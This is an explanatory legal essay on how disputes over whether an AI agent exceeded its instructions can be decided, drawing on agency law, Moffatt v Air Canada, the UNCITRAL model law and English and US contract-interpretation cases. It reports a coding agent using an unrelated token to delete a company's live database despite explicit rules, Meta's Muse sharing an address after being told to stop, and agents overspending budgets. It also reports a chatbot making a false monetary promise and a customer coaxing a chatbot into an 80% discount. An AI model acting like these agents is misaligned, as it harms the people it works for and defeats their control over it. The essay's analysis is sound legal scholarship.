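# Deciding whether an AI agent violated its mandate

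## What is being decided when an agent is said to have broken its mandate?

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions for someone, such as buying goods, writing code or moving data. Most current agents combine a large language model, which plans the steps, with tools that carry them out. The term has no settled definition, but *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as systems that usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal the user sets.

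People instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which leaves gaps. When the result disappoints them, they may complain that the agent did something nobody told it to do. Someone, perhaps a bank's dispute desk, an arbitrator or a court, then has to decide whether the complaint is right. The law has long dealt with the same complaint about human agents, and most of the vocabulary comes from there. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The counterparty is the seller, platform or other outsider the agent deals with. The provider, a new party, is the company that builds or runs the agent. The mandate is everything that sets what the agent may and must do for its principal.

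Suppose a small US firm tells its agent, "Book a refundable hotel room within walking distance of the conference, three nights, no more than $200 a night." The agent books a room at $189 a night, and the firm is unhappy about four things. A compulsory hotel fee of $25 a night brings the bill to $642, more than the $600 that three nights at $200 would cost. The hotel is 2.1 km from the conference. If the firm cancels, it gets only hotel credit. The agent also joined the hotel's loyalty scheme, which the instruction did not mention, to get the $189 rate.

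If a human assistant had made this booking, the firm would know whom to blame. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US agency law that courts often use, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. The human agent then has a duty to stay within the authority given and to follow lawful instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who is authorized to spend $100 on overnight delivery but spends $150, and who may have to pay the $50 difference. By the same reasoning, a human booker who broke the hotel cap might owe the firm $42.

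Software cannot agree to anything and has no money. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as an intermediary. Agency law therefore applies to the hotel case only by analogy, and according to the law firm Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, US courts have not yet squarely addressed how far that analogy goes. For now, the firm in the hotel case either bears the $42 or recovers it from the provider or the hotel, and each outcome needs its own legal reason.

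### What a mandate consists of

The sentence about the hotel is the most visible part of the mandate, but up to five layers can affect what the agent may do.

| Layer | Who sets it | What it might contain in the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user | The sentence about the hotel |
| Settings and permissions | The principal, through the product's controls | A card limit, a list of approved booking sites |
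| Standing instructions | The firm that deploys the agent | A travel policy, or a ban on opening new accounts |
| Published rules | The provider | When the agent has to ask before it pays |
| Law | Legislatures, regulators and courts | Consumer protection, privacy, limits on access to other people's systems |

In the hotel case, one small firm sets the top three layers. When a travel company offers an agent to the public, the company writes the standing instructions and its customers write the requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, shows how the layers can combine to cause damage. A user asks for a draft reply to a customer's complaint. The company has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set the workflow to send without confirmation. If private information goes out, the user's prompt is not enough to explain it.

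A provider's rule can change what the parties dispute. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, and Wagman (2026) notes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that a human still has to approve every purchase its agents make. Under such a rule, somebody at the firm would have approved the room, and the dispute would be about whether the approval screen showed the $25 fee and the credit-only refund. Wagman expects the safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval for each purchase does little more than speed up checkout.

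The law limits what a principal can put into a mandate. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US case over an AI shopping agent, the court at the preliminary injunction stage gave controlling weight to Amazon's express ban on automated access, even where a user had told the agent to enter the site. According to Venable, an agent may have its user's full authority and still lack permission to enter a system.

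People most easily mistake the permissions layer for the whole mandate. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of a system that records a user's consent to spend up to $500 on office supplies. The record doesn't settle whether the agent may change brands, use an unfamiliar merchant or pay for faster shipping. It shows what the software would allow, which is useful evidence of what the principal wanted but is far from proof. The hotel booking might pass every technical check on the firm's card and still be the wrong booking. When layers contradict one another, an adjudicator also needs rules of interpretation to decide which prevails.

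### Three questions inside one complaint

People often say that the agent in an episode like this "went rogue". The phrase combines three questions that need different kinds of answer.

Deciding whether an agent broke its mandate involves three questions. The first is what happened, which in the hotel case means which room the agent booked, the price and terms, and the steps it took. The second is what the mandate meant, for instance whether "no more than $200 a night" includes a compulsory fee. The third is what the consequences are, namely whether the firm still owes the hotel and whether anyone owes the firm. The booking confirmation answers most of the first question. Nobody disputes the $25 fee or the 2.1 km, but the parties disagree about what the mandate meant and who owes money.

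In September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, criticized the use of "rogue" to describe AI. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports his position that people are responsible for what their AI tools do. According to Brinsa, Ferguson added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. Even if an agent followed its instructions, deciding whether it broke its mandate still requires asking whose instructions they were, in which layer they appeared, and what they meant. Brinsa also notes that Ferguson was stating an enforcement view that no statute, rule or court decision supported.

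Many complaints about agents can reasonably be treated as disputes about what an instruction meant, because nobody can list in advance every acceptable act or every constraint. Riedl and Desai call this problem under-specification and point out that computer science and agency law both struggle with it. When a principal says "send this by overnight mail" without naming a carrier, the law expects a human agent to choose one sensibly. Instructions normally leave such gaps, and it is normal for people to dispute how the agent filled them.

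FBT Gibbons describes a dispute that begins when a user tells an agent to reorder "the usual" printer toner. That could mean the last one bought, the one bought most often or the one from the employer's approved vendor. The usual toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The merchant can show that it completed the order and delivered the product. The platform can show that the agent followed its substitution rule and stayed below its spending limit. This evidence is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the user's instruction covered that purchase.

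How a complaint is classified affects how it is handled. Card networks and merchants built their fraud checks to catch stolen credentials and hijacked accounts, so a claim that a genuine agent exceeded its instructions reaches them mislabelled as a chargeback or a fraud report. An engineer who treats the hotel booking as a malfunction will look for a defect in the model, while an adjudicator who treats it as a dispute about meaning will look at the wording, the settings and the firm's earlier bookings. The adjudicator can also use the methods courts use to interpret contracts.

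This classification can be overused. In Wagman's example, an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget chooses nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The choice of hotel may be a matter of interpretation, but the wrong weekend is a mistake, assuming the family gave the dates. A provider that could call every error an ambiguity would rarely lose a dispute. The agent may also never have checked the hotel's distance, in which case it never interpreted "walking distance" at all, and a clever argument about the phrase afterwards should not hide that.

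### Where a clear prohibition leaves nothing to interpret

In April 2026 a coding agent was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a problem with a credential in a test environment. As Brinsa recounts, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were lost too. The episode took about nine seconds, and no step required human confirmation.

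PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and by Brinsa's account the agent broke them. It stayed within its technical access, since the token worked, but no plausible reading of the mandate allowed the deletion. An adjudicator would therefore not need to interpret the mandate and would only have to settle questions of fact (what the agent did and how it got access to the token) and consequence (who pays for the lost data and whether the company's own arrangements reduce its claim).

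A user and an agent can move from one kind of dispute to the other. *Muse Said He Was Home*, a blog post from Chatbots Behaving Badly, describes how the tech reviewer Matt Robb let Meta's personal agent Muse handle messages from buyers for a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, and gave it his address as the pickup location. Muse accepted a lower price, sent a buyer the address and, when the buyer arrived at the apartment building, replied "Yep I'm here!" while Robb was out. Whether "handle the messages" included accepting an offer or choosing when to release the address is debatable. Robb then explicitly told Muse to stop sharing his address, which settled whether it was allowed to do so. When he tested the instruction with friends, by his account, Muse shared the address again.

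The hotel case is close because it depends on whether the price cap includes fees. If the room had cost $240 a night before any fee, the agent would clearly have broken the cap under either interpretation.

### Who is complaining about whom

The same booking can produce three separate disputes, and the mandate does different work in each.

When the principal sues the provider, the main complaint is that the agent broke its mandate, but proving that may not be enough. The principal also has to show that the provider broke a promise in its terms or neglected a duty of care, or that a consumer-protection rule applies. The IMDA working group, more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, mostly thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many such cases, but they were less comfortable about the practicalities. Their paper separates model developers, tooling providers, platform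 providers and system providers, so "the provider" may be four companies, each with part of the evidence. Contracts can divide the risk in advance, but customers with little bargaining power may end up accepting most of it. The group left open who should bear the loss when everyone took proper safeguards and the agent still departed from its instructions.

Wagman finds no current rule that decides among the candidates, and suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it moved certain counterfeit-fraud losses onto whichever party had not adopted chip technology. The suggestion is of limited help with the hotel booking, because the firm could have written "including all fees" at no cost and the provider could have had the agent check for fees at little cost.

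A claim against the provider may also concern loyalty, which is separate from obedience. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The price is within the limit, but a human agent who did this would have violated a duty of loyalty. The firm in the hotel case might reasonably want to know whether the provider earned anything from the loyalty scheme.

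Public authorities such as the FTC look instead at what a company told the public and at patterns of harm. The FTC might investigate a thousand hotel bookings with hidden fees, but it is unlikely to rule on whether one firm's spending cap covered a $25 fee. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency has opened an industry-wide investigation of the dangers AI developers' products pose to consumers, and plans to seek testimony from executives. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* argues that consumer-protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not.

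The remaining dispute is between the principal and the counterparty. Suppose the firm wants to get out of the room booking and tells the hotel that its agent had no right to make it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) identifies two arguments that principals typically use to escape an agent's acts. They argue that there was never a principal-agent relationship, or that the agent exceeded its authority. The second argument is the same complaint that the agent broke its mandate, but raised against an outsider who may never have seen the mandate.

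### Why breaking an internal limit may not undo the deal

Agency law protects third parties through apparent authority. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an actor has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the actor has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Actual authority is the power the principal has really given, and it depends on what the agent could reasonably understand from the principal's instructions. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) says that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the third party's. An agent can therefore have apparent authority without actual authority.

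The hotel received a booking in the firm's name, with the firm's card, at the hotel's advertised price, and could not see the $200 cap. If the firm gave the agent its account and card, that conduct is a plausible basis for the hotel's belief that the agent was authorised, and the firm probably has to honour the booking even if the agent broke the mandate. The hotel would find it harder to hold the firm to the loyalty scheme, since power to book a room does not obviously include power to accept a scheme's separate terms.

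Under *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for the western states, apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. The principal must have caused the outsider's belief that the agent had authority, and the outsider must have reasonably relied on that belief to his or her detriment. An agent's own claim that it has authority to book is therefore not enough by itself. FBT Gibbons sees a difficulty here that seldom arises with human agents. A merchant may see only a request from an agent that some platform recognises, so its belief may rest on signals from the platform rather than on anything the principal did.

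The firm's later conduct also matters. If it learns all the terms and still sends its employee to stay there for three nights, it has probably ratified the booking, meaning it has accepted the booking as if it had authorised it from the start.

The requirement of reasonable belief also excludes opportunists. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a small British business whose customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. Hinojosa argues that businesses should stand behind what their chatbots promise, because they choose to deploy them and customers cannot check the bot's instructions. This argument is strong when a customer asks a simple question and gets a wrong answer, but much weaker when the customer has spent an hour persuading the chatbot.

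The best-known ruling in this area is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to its reply, a passenger could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused because its policy, published on another page of the same website, excluded requests made after travel.

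Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees.

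In *Moffatt*, Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an inaccurate statement made negligently, reasonable reliance and resulting loss. He did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, and he did not apply apparent authority, so the decision is narrower than commentators suggest when they cite it, as they often do, as a case about an AI agent that bound its company. Air Canada's contractual defence failed because it did not file as evidence the tariff terms it relied on, and a better-prepared airline might have fared better. The lesson for other agents is that a company's internal policy did not protect it from an outsider who reasonably relied on its system's statements.

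A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The chatbot insisted on its answer, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that the user sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which the user did. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reports that neither side appealed. The City News Service quotes the court's reasoning that AI "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent". Apparent authority would probably have produced the same result, since nothing in Liang's account suggests that the developer had led anyone to believe its chatbot could pledge the company's money. The court's broader reasoning is harder to apply to agents whose purpose is to make contracts.

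### Unexpected actions under the UNCITRAL model law

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), covers any computer system that can act without requiring human review, including AI systems whose outputs nobody can predict exactly. A model law is a template that has no force until a state enacts it.

Article 7 links each action to a person, following whatever procedure the parties have agreed. If they have not agreed one, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, and a court cannot refuse to attribute it to that person solely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's official guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. It also separates attribution from liability, leaves agency law in place, and does not affect any claim a user may have against the provider.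 The hotel booking is therefore the firm's act, but attributing it to the firm does not settle the consequences.

Article 8 offers a way out, but only in states that choose to adopt it. UNCITRAL printed it in square brackets as an optional provision, because some of those who drafted the law thought existing rules on mistake were enough and that a special rule might interfere with them. Under article 8 the other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions both hold:

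- the party to whom the action belongs could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The parties can contract out of this rule, so a booking site's terms could remove it. The rule also does not settle who has to prove the two conditions. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* for the European Law Institute, which had not adopted their May draft when they circulated it.

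The firm would struggle under article 8. During the drafting, delegates described an action as unexpected if the party, knowing of it from the outset, would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. Paying $14 a night over the cap hardly meets that description, although the credit-only refund might. The second condition is the greater obstacle, because the hotel did not know about the instruction. The answer could change if the agent had asked the hotel in a message for a room with a cash refund, and the hotel's system had replied by confirming a credit-only booking.

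## How should unclear instructions be read?

The hotel dispute is largely about what two phrases mean, "no more than $200 a night" and "refundable", and each side can offer a meaning that suits it. Courts have long settled the same kind of dispute over contracts, and their rules for doing so, called contract interpretation, are the closest thing the law has to a method for reading a mandate.

### Whose meaning counts

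Common-law courts generally read contracts objectively. They ask what a reasonable person in the reader's position would have taken the words to mean, and disregard what the writer privately had in mind. Lord Hoffmann gave the best-known English statement of this in the House of Lords case *Investors Compensation Scheme v. West Bromwich Building Society* (1997) (*ICS*). He wrote that interpretation means finding what the document would convey to a reasonable person with all the background knowledge reasonably available to the parties when they made the contract.

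Hoffmann discussed an example from Lewis Carroll in which Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". Alice could not have realised this until he told her, but if she could have inferred it from the background, she would have understood him despite the odd word. Similarly, whoever typed the hotel instruction may sincerely have meant the $200 to cover everything, but this helps the firm only if the words or the background would have shown it to the reader.

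The rule protects a reader who has to act on the words before any dispute arises. It also excludes evidence that is easy to invent, since a party losing money on a contract can usually claim to have meant something that would cost it less. Even honest evidence may not help. In *Arnold v Britton and Others* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case about service charges, Lord Neuberger doubted that the original drafting notes would have helped, because they would probably have shown only what one party thought the clause meant.

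An intention can count if the reader knew about it. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome, publishes model principles for international commercial contracts, and *Chapter 4* covers interpretation. Under article 4.1, a contract is read according to the parties' common intention, or as a reasonable person would understand it if no common intention can be established. Article 4.2 covers statements made by one party alone, and an instruction to an agent is such a statement. The speaker's intention governs if the other party knew it or could not have been unaware of it. Otherwise, the statement is read as a reasonable person "of the same kind as the other party" would have understood it in that situation. If the firm had told its agent a month earlier that its hotel caps always include fees, that intention would count.

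It is less obvious who is "of the same kind" as a piece of software. UNIDROIT explains the phrase in terms of linguistic knowledge, technical skill and business experience, so the natural stand-in is a competent human booker with the same access as the agent. This standard could be demanding, because an agent with permission to search the firm's mailbox may have years of receipts and travel complaints to draw on, far more than a human assistant would remember.

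### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

"Unclear" covers three different problems, and an adjudicator handles each of them differently.

A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings and the adjudicator has to pick one. UNIDROIT gives the example of a Canadian manufacturer that has always quoted a US retailer in Canadian dollars and then makes an offer in "dollars". Unless there is evidence otherwise, the offer is in Canadian dollars because of their past practice. "Refundable" is also ambiguous, since it could mean refundable in cash or in any form.

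A vague word has one meaning with no sharp boundary. Everyone knows what "walking distance" means, but people will disagree about whether it includes 2.1 km, or some 25 minutes on foot. A dictionary can't settle that, so the adjudicator has to draw a line for this case, and the background usually shows where. In another of UNIDROIT's examples, a publisher tells an author that the page count in their contract is there for administrative reasons and that the author can exceed it substantially. The contract says "about 300 pages", and the author delivers 500. Without the publisher's assurance, that would look like a breach.

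An instruction is silent when it contains no words on the point, as with the loyalty scheme. The adjudicator then supplies a term. Article 4.8 of the UNIDROIT Principles bases this term on the parties' intention, the nature and purpose of the contract, good faith and reasonableness. A power to book a hotel room plausibly includes the small steps a booking requires, such as giving the guest's name. Joining the loyalty scheme was necessary to get the $189 rate but not to get a room, so the firm has a fair argument that the implied term does not cover it. The provider would reply that the firm cared about price and that the scheme cost nothing.

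Lauren Scholz, a legal academic quoted by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, argues that vague instructions to an algorithm cannot supply the objectively manifested intent that a contractual promise needs. Taken at full strength, this would release the firm whose agent made the booking, because "walking distance" is vague. Almost every instruction is vague somewhere, so the argument would release almost every user. Oliver, whom Gilbert + Tobin also cites, takes the opposite view and treats anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts as offering to accept whatever terms it agrees. Both theories concern whether the user is bound to the outsider. An adjudicator who accepts either one must still work out what the user's instruction meant.

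### How far context can move the words in England

Judges who accept the objective reading still disagree about how much weight to give the background against the text. *ICS* shows how much weight background can have. Retired homeowners had lost money on investment plans that a financial firm marketed together with a building society. A compensation scheme paid them, and in return they signed a form that transferred their legal claims to the scheme. The form let them keep "Any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" that would reduce their debt to the building society. Rescission is the undoing of a contract.

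The clause, read by ordinary grammar, let the investors keep every claim of that kind, including claims for damages. The trial judge found this commercially ridiculous and read the clause as though the bracket opened after "rescission", leaving the investors only their rescission claims. The Court of Appeal held that the words could not have that meaning, but the House of Lords sided with the trial judge. Hoffmann compared the clause to a lease that bans "any pets (whether neutered Persian cats or otherwise)", where any reader would sense that something had gone wrong. He wrote that background can help readers choose between two meanings of an ambiguous word, and can also show that the parties used the wrong words.

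Lord Lloyd dissented. He accepted that a court may read a contract in light of its purpose, but said that "creative interpretation is another thing altogether". He also thought an ordinary investor reading the form would take the clause as written and find the result fair. So a lay user, and not only a lawyer, may expect the text to be read first.

*Arnold* moved the emphasis back towards the text. Twenty-five leases of holiday chalets in South Wales set a service charge of £90 for the first year, rising by 10% every year. The tenants argued that the clause required them to pay only a fair share of the landlord's costs, capped at that figure. According to the court's press summary, *Arnold (Respondent) v Britton and others (Appellants)* (2015), the charge on a lease granted in 1980 would pass £2,500 in 2015 and £550,000 by 2072. The majority of four still held the tenants to the wording.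 Inflation had run above 10% for several years around the time of the leases, so the clause could have looked like a gamble for both sides, and a court does not rescue people from bargains that turn out badly. Lord Carnwath, dissenting, thought the landlord's reading so commercially improbable that only the clearest words could justify it.

The majority in *Arnold v Britton & Ors* left room for context. As the barrister McCormick (2015) summarises it, the less clear the words are, the more readily a court may depart from their natural meaning, but it should not go looking for drafting flaws.

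Four years before *Arnold*, the Supreme Court in *Rainy Sky v Kookmin Bank* endorsed a comment, quoted by Duncan (2015) in *Oxwich Park*, that commercially minded judges rank a contract's purpose above "niceties of language". Counsel in *Wood v. Capita Insurance Service Limited* (2017) therefore argued that *Arnold* had "rowed back" from *Rainy Sky*. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and described textual and contextual reading as two tools for interpreting a contract. How much each tool helps depends on how the contract was made. The text may be enough to settle the meaning of a complex agreement negotiated by skilled professionals, while the background matters more when a contract is informal, brief or made without professional help.

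Not everyone was reassured. Lord Sumption, who sat on both cases, said in a lecture soon afterwards that judges like to speculate about businessmen's motives, and he called this "a luxurious occupation" (Newington-Bridges, 2017, *Wood v Capita Insurance Services*).

For reading a mandate, the scale in *Wood* is more useful than the dispute over *Arnold*. An instruction typed in ten seconds is about as informal and brief as a legally relevant text can be, so its background should weigh heavily. Professionals draft and review a provider's published rules, so the wording of those rules should carry more weight. One mandate may include both kinds of text, and each layer may then need to be read differently.

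### Four corners or all the circumstances in the United States

American courts disagree about whether a judge who finds a written contract clear on its face may still consider its background. New York's courts are well known for the four-corners rule, under which the judge decides from the document alone. The California Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Pacific Gas & E. Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage etc. Co.* (1968).

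A contractor agreed to replace the cover of a power company's steam turbine and to indemnify the company against "all loss, damage, expense and liability" from injury to property. The cover fell and damaged the turbine, and repairs cost $25,144.51. The contractor offered evidence, including admissions by the company's own people, that both sides had meant the clause to cover only other people's property. The trial judge said the wording was classic for a clause of that limited kind, but held that its plain language covered the turbine too, and refused to hear the evidence.

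Chief Justice Traynor reversed the judgment. He reasoned that a judge who relies on plain meaning is already relying on outside evidence, namely the judge's own linguistic education and experience. Under his two-step procedure, the judge first looks provisionally at all credible evidence of what the parties meant and asks whether the language is "reasonably susceptible" of the meaning that the evidence supports. The judge then admits the evidence only if the language meets that test, and uses it to help decide which meaning is right. Traynor listed earlier cases in which trade usage had changed the meaning of an apparently plain word, so that a "ton" was 2,240 pounds and "north" meant magnetic north.

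Klass (2016), in *On Plain Meaning and Pacific Gas*, quotes one of the rule's critics, the federal judge Alex Kozinski, who complained that even sophisticated parties with lawyers and clear wording cannot avoid expensive litigation if one of them wants it badly enough. But Klass points out that the intermediate appeal court had found against the power company without any outside evidence, because a California statute defined indemnifying as saving someone from a "legal consequence", and a broken turbine is not one. Two courts had each thought the clause's plain meaning was clear, yet they read it in opposite ways. Klass adds that there is little data on how often outside evidence creates doubts that a good lawyer could not have found in the text.

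Kozinski's complaint is stronger in a dispute over $42 than in one over a turbine, because a full hearing on the background would cost many times $42. But much of the background to an agent's instruction is already recorded in one conversation and a settings page, which makes it cheaper to examine than engineers' memories.

### Which words are in the mandate

An adjudicator has to know which words count before interpreting them. Under the parol evidence rule, parties who have put their final agreement in writing cannot use outside evidence to add to, subtract from or vary its terms. Even Traynor accepted this, but said a court must first find out what the terms mean. Parties often reinforce the rule with a merger clause stating that the document contains their whole agreement. UNIDROIT treats as a separate question how far such a clause also bars using earlier negotiations to interpret the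 document.

A merger clause in a provider's terms of service would settle what the provider and the firm agreed to. It should not cancel the firm's later instructions, since the service exists to receive them.

It is harder to decide whether to consider earlier messages in the same conversation. English law excludes prior negotiations when interpreting a contract, for what Hoffmann called reasons of practical policy. Article 4.3 of the UNIDROIT Principles expressly admits them, along with the parties' established practices and later conduct, and the 2016 edition has the same list (UNIDROIT, 2016). The English exclusion fits agents badly. Suppose a user asks for a room under $150, dislikes the results and then types "fine, no more than $200". The user was not bargaining with the agent. The earlier message no longer sets the limit, but it is good evidence that the user cares about price, so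 an adjudicator should consider it.

Later instructions normally replace earlier ones, because a principal may change its mind and the newest message is the best evidence of what it now wants. This rule works only between instructions of equal authority. An employee's message today does not override the firm's travel policy from last year unless the employee has the power to change that policy.

Under UNIDROIT, no contract term outranks another by default, but specific provisions prevail over general ones, and the parties may set their own hierarchy. If the firm's policy required the agent to find the best price but also banned it from opening new accounts, the specific ban would decide the loyalty-scheme complaint in the firm's favour.

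### When the layers conflict

AI companies have already written hierarchies for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contains a "chain of command". The encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists the five levels of authority in the versions before October 2026: root rules that nobody can override, system rules from OpenAI, instructions from developers, instructions from users, and guidelines that context can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the one with higher authority. An implied preference is enough to change some defaults, such as tone, but changing others, such as truthfulness, takes an explicit instruction.

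The same document says the model should fill in by itself any details that instructions leave out, while controlling side effects, which includes avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions proportionate and reducing bad surprises. In the hotel case, this guidance favours the cash-refund rate over the credit-only one, because a booking that can be refunded in cash is easier to undo.

OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that more capable models have to understand human intentions, not just interpret specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. That is close to Hoffmann's approach. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model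 Spec* (2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, so the change may be smaller than the announcement suggests.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the firms that deploy the model), then users, though Anthropic does not treat the order as strict. Anthropic wants the model to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally.

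These rankings determine which instruction a model should follow, but not what a user's words meant or whether the user has a justified complaint. Suppose a travel company's public booking agent has a standing instruction, hidden from customers, to sell only prepaid rates. A customer asks for a refundable room and gets a prepaid one. Under the chain of command, the agent was right to obey the company's restriction. But on an objective reading, "refundable" keeps its ordinary meaning, because the customer could not have known about the restriction. The agent should have replied that it could not book refundable rooms. If the company had displayed the restriction beside the box where customers type, the request would be read in light of it, and the complaint would be much weaker.

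An adjudicator should be careful about treating a published spec as a promise. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave, and says it covers the model but not the whole product. A spec is better evidence against the provider than against the user, because the provider knows how it intends its agent to read instructions, while few users have read the spec.

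### Does the $25 fee count?

With the compulsory fee, the room cost $214 a night. Whether the agent broke the cap depends on what "$200 a night" measures.

An adjudicator who starts with the text would read "no more than" as setting a ceiling, and the instruction makes no exception for fees. The firm could not have had the room without paying the $25 fee, so the price of a night is most naturally read as $214. The provider's best textual argument is that hotels use "a night" to quote the room rate, and that the cap appears in a sentence about the room. The provider could add that taxes are also compulsory, yet a travel policy may well set its cap before tax. That argument has some force, but a charge that the hotel sets and keeps looks more like part of the price than a tax does.

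Under *Arnold*, the provider cannot argue that a cap including fees would have been unwise because it would have ruled out most hotels near the conference. The firm also cannot rely on money troubles that began after the booking.

An adjudicator who starts with context would ask why the firm set a limit. The obvious reason is to control what it spends, which again favours $214. The result could be reversed if the firm's policy reimburses room rates up to $200 and pays fees from another budget, or if the firm accepted three earlier bookings with fees above the cap without objecting. The provider would lose its argument from trade usage, however, if booking sites normally include compulsory fees in the nightly price.

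On the basic facts, both schools would count the fee toward the cap. They would disagree only if the reimbursement policy exists. A strict four-corners judge who thought the cap was clear would not consider the policy and would find for the firm. Under *Pacific Gas*, the judge would consider the policy, decide that "$200 a night" can reasonably refer to the room rate, and probably find for the provider, assuming the agent had access to the policy.

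If a user sets a plain maximum price, an agent that pays more has exceeded it however the instruction is interpreted. Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which AI agents shopping for a phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and closer to 20% when the budget was in the middle of the range.

### Is hotel credit a refund?

In ordinary English, a refund is the return of money someone paid. On a text-first reading, a booking that returns only hotel credit is not refundable, and the firm has a stronger case here than on the fee. The provider might point out that shops speak of a "refund in store credit", but the need to add "in store credit" suggests that "refund" alone means money.

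The hotel's terms may define its credit-only rate as refundable. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) describes how several sets of terms can apply to one purchase, from the agent platform's to the merchant's, and gives the example of an agent that books a nonrefundable fare on terms the user never reviewed. The hotel's definition may well govern what the hotel owes the firm, but it should not determine what "refundable" means in the firm's instruction, which the firm wrote before the agent had chosen a hotel.

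UNIDROIT's Article 4.5 prefers a reading that gives every term some effect, but this does not settle whether "refundable" includes rates refunded as credit. If the only choice were between credit and nothing, the provider's reading would still give "refundable" an effect, because the word would exclude rates that return nothing.

Context is more useful here. People ask for refundable rooms because their plans may change, and $642 in credit at a single hotel could be worth very little to a small firm attending one conference in a city it seldom visits. The same credit is nearly as good as cash to a firm that sends someone to that hotel every month. If such a firm had also repeatedly accepted credit without complaint, a context-first adjudicator could reasonably find for the provider. Nothing in the hotel case suggests such a history, so the firm should win this point under both approaches.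 Whether an honest misreading excuses the agent is a separate question.

### Who drafted the mandate?

If a term is still unclear after all this, many courts read it against the party that supplied it, a rule lawyers call *contra proferentem*. UNIDROIT includes the rule as article 4.6 and explains that whoever chose the wording should bear the risk that it is unclear, especially when the other side had no chance to negotiate. The intermediate court in *Pacific Gas* used the rule as a second reason to rule against the power company, which had drafted the indemnity clause.

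There is reason to apply the rule that unclear wording is read against its writer only weakly to a user who typed a hotel request without negotiating it with anyone. The rule exists to protect people who had to accept somebody else's words, and a provider is hardly in that position. The provider designed the system that receives the instruction, and it could have made the agent ask whether the cap included fees.

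It makes more sense to ask who supplied the word in dispute. Suppose the provider's booking form has a field marked "maximum price per night" and a switch marked "refundable". The firm entered the number and set the switch, but the provider wrote the labels, so any doubt about what they mean should count against the provider. The labels are also standard terms, which under UNIDROIT are interpreted primarily according to the reasonable expectations of their average users. The same reasoning applies when an agent restates a request before acting. If it replies that it will book "a flexible rate under $200" and the user approves, the provider's system supplied the word "flexible", although the user may have accepted a change to the original instruction by approving the summary.

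### Can contract rules govern a one-sided instruction?

A critic could fairly say that rules for interpreting contracts shouldn't be applied to instructions. Both parties to a contract had a chance to protect themselves, whereas an instruction comes from one person, often in a hurry, and the recipient's whole job is to serve that person.

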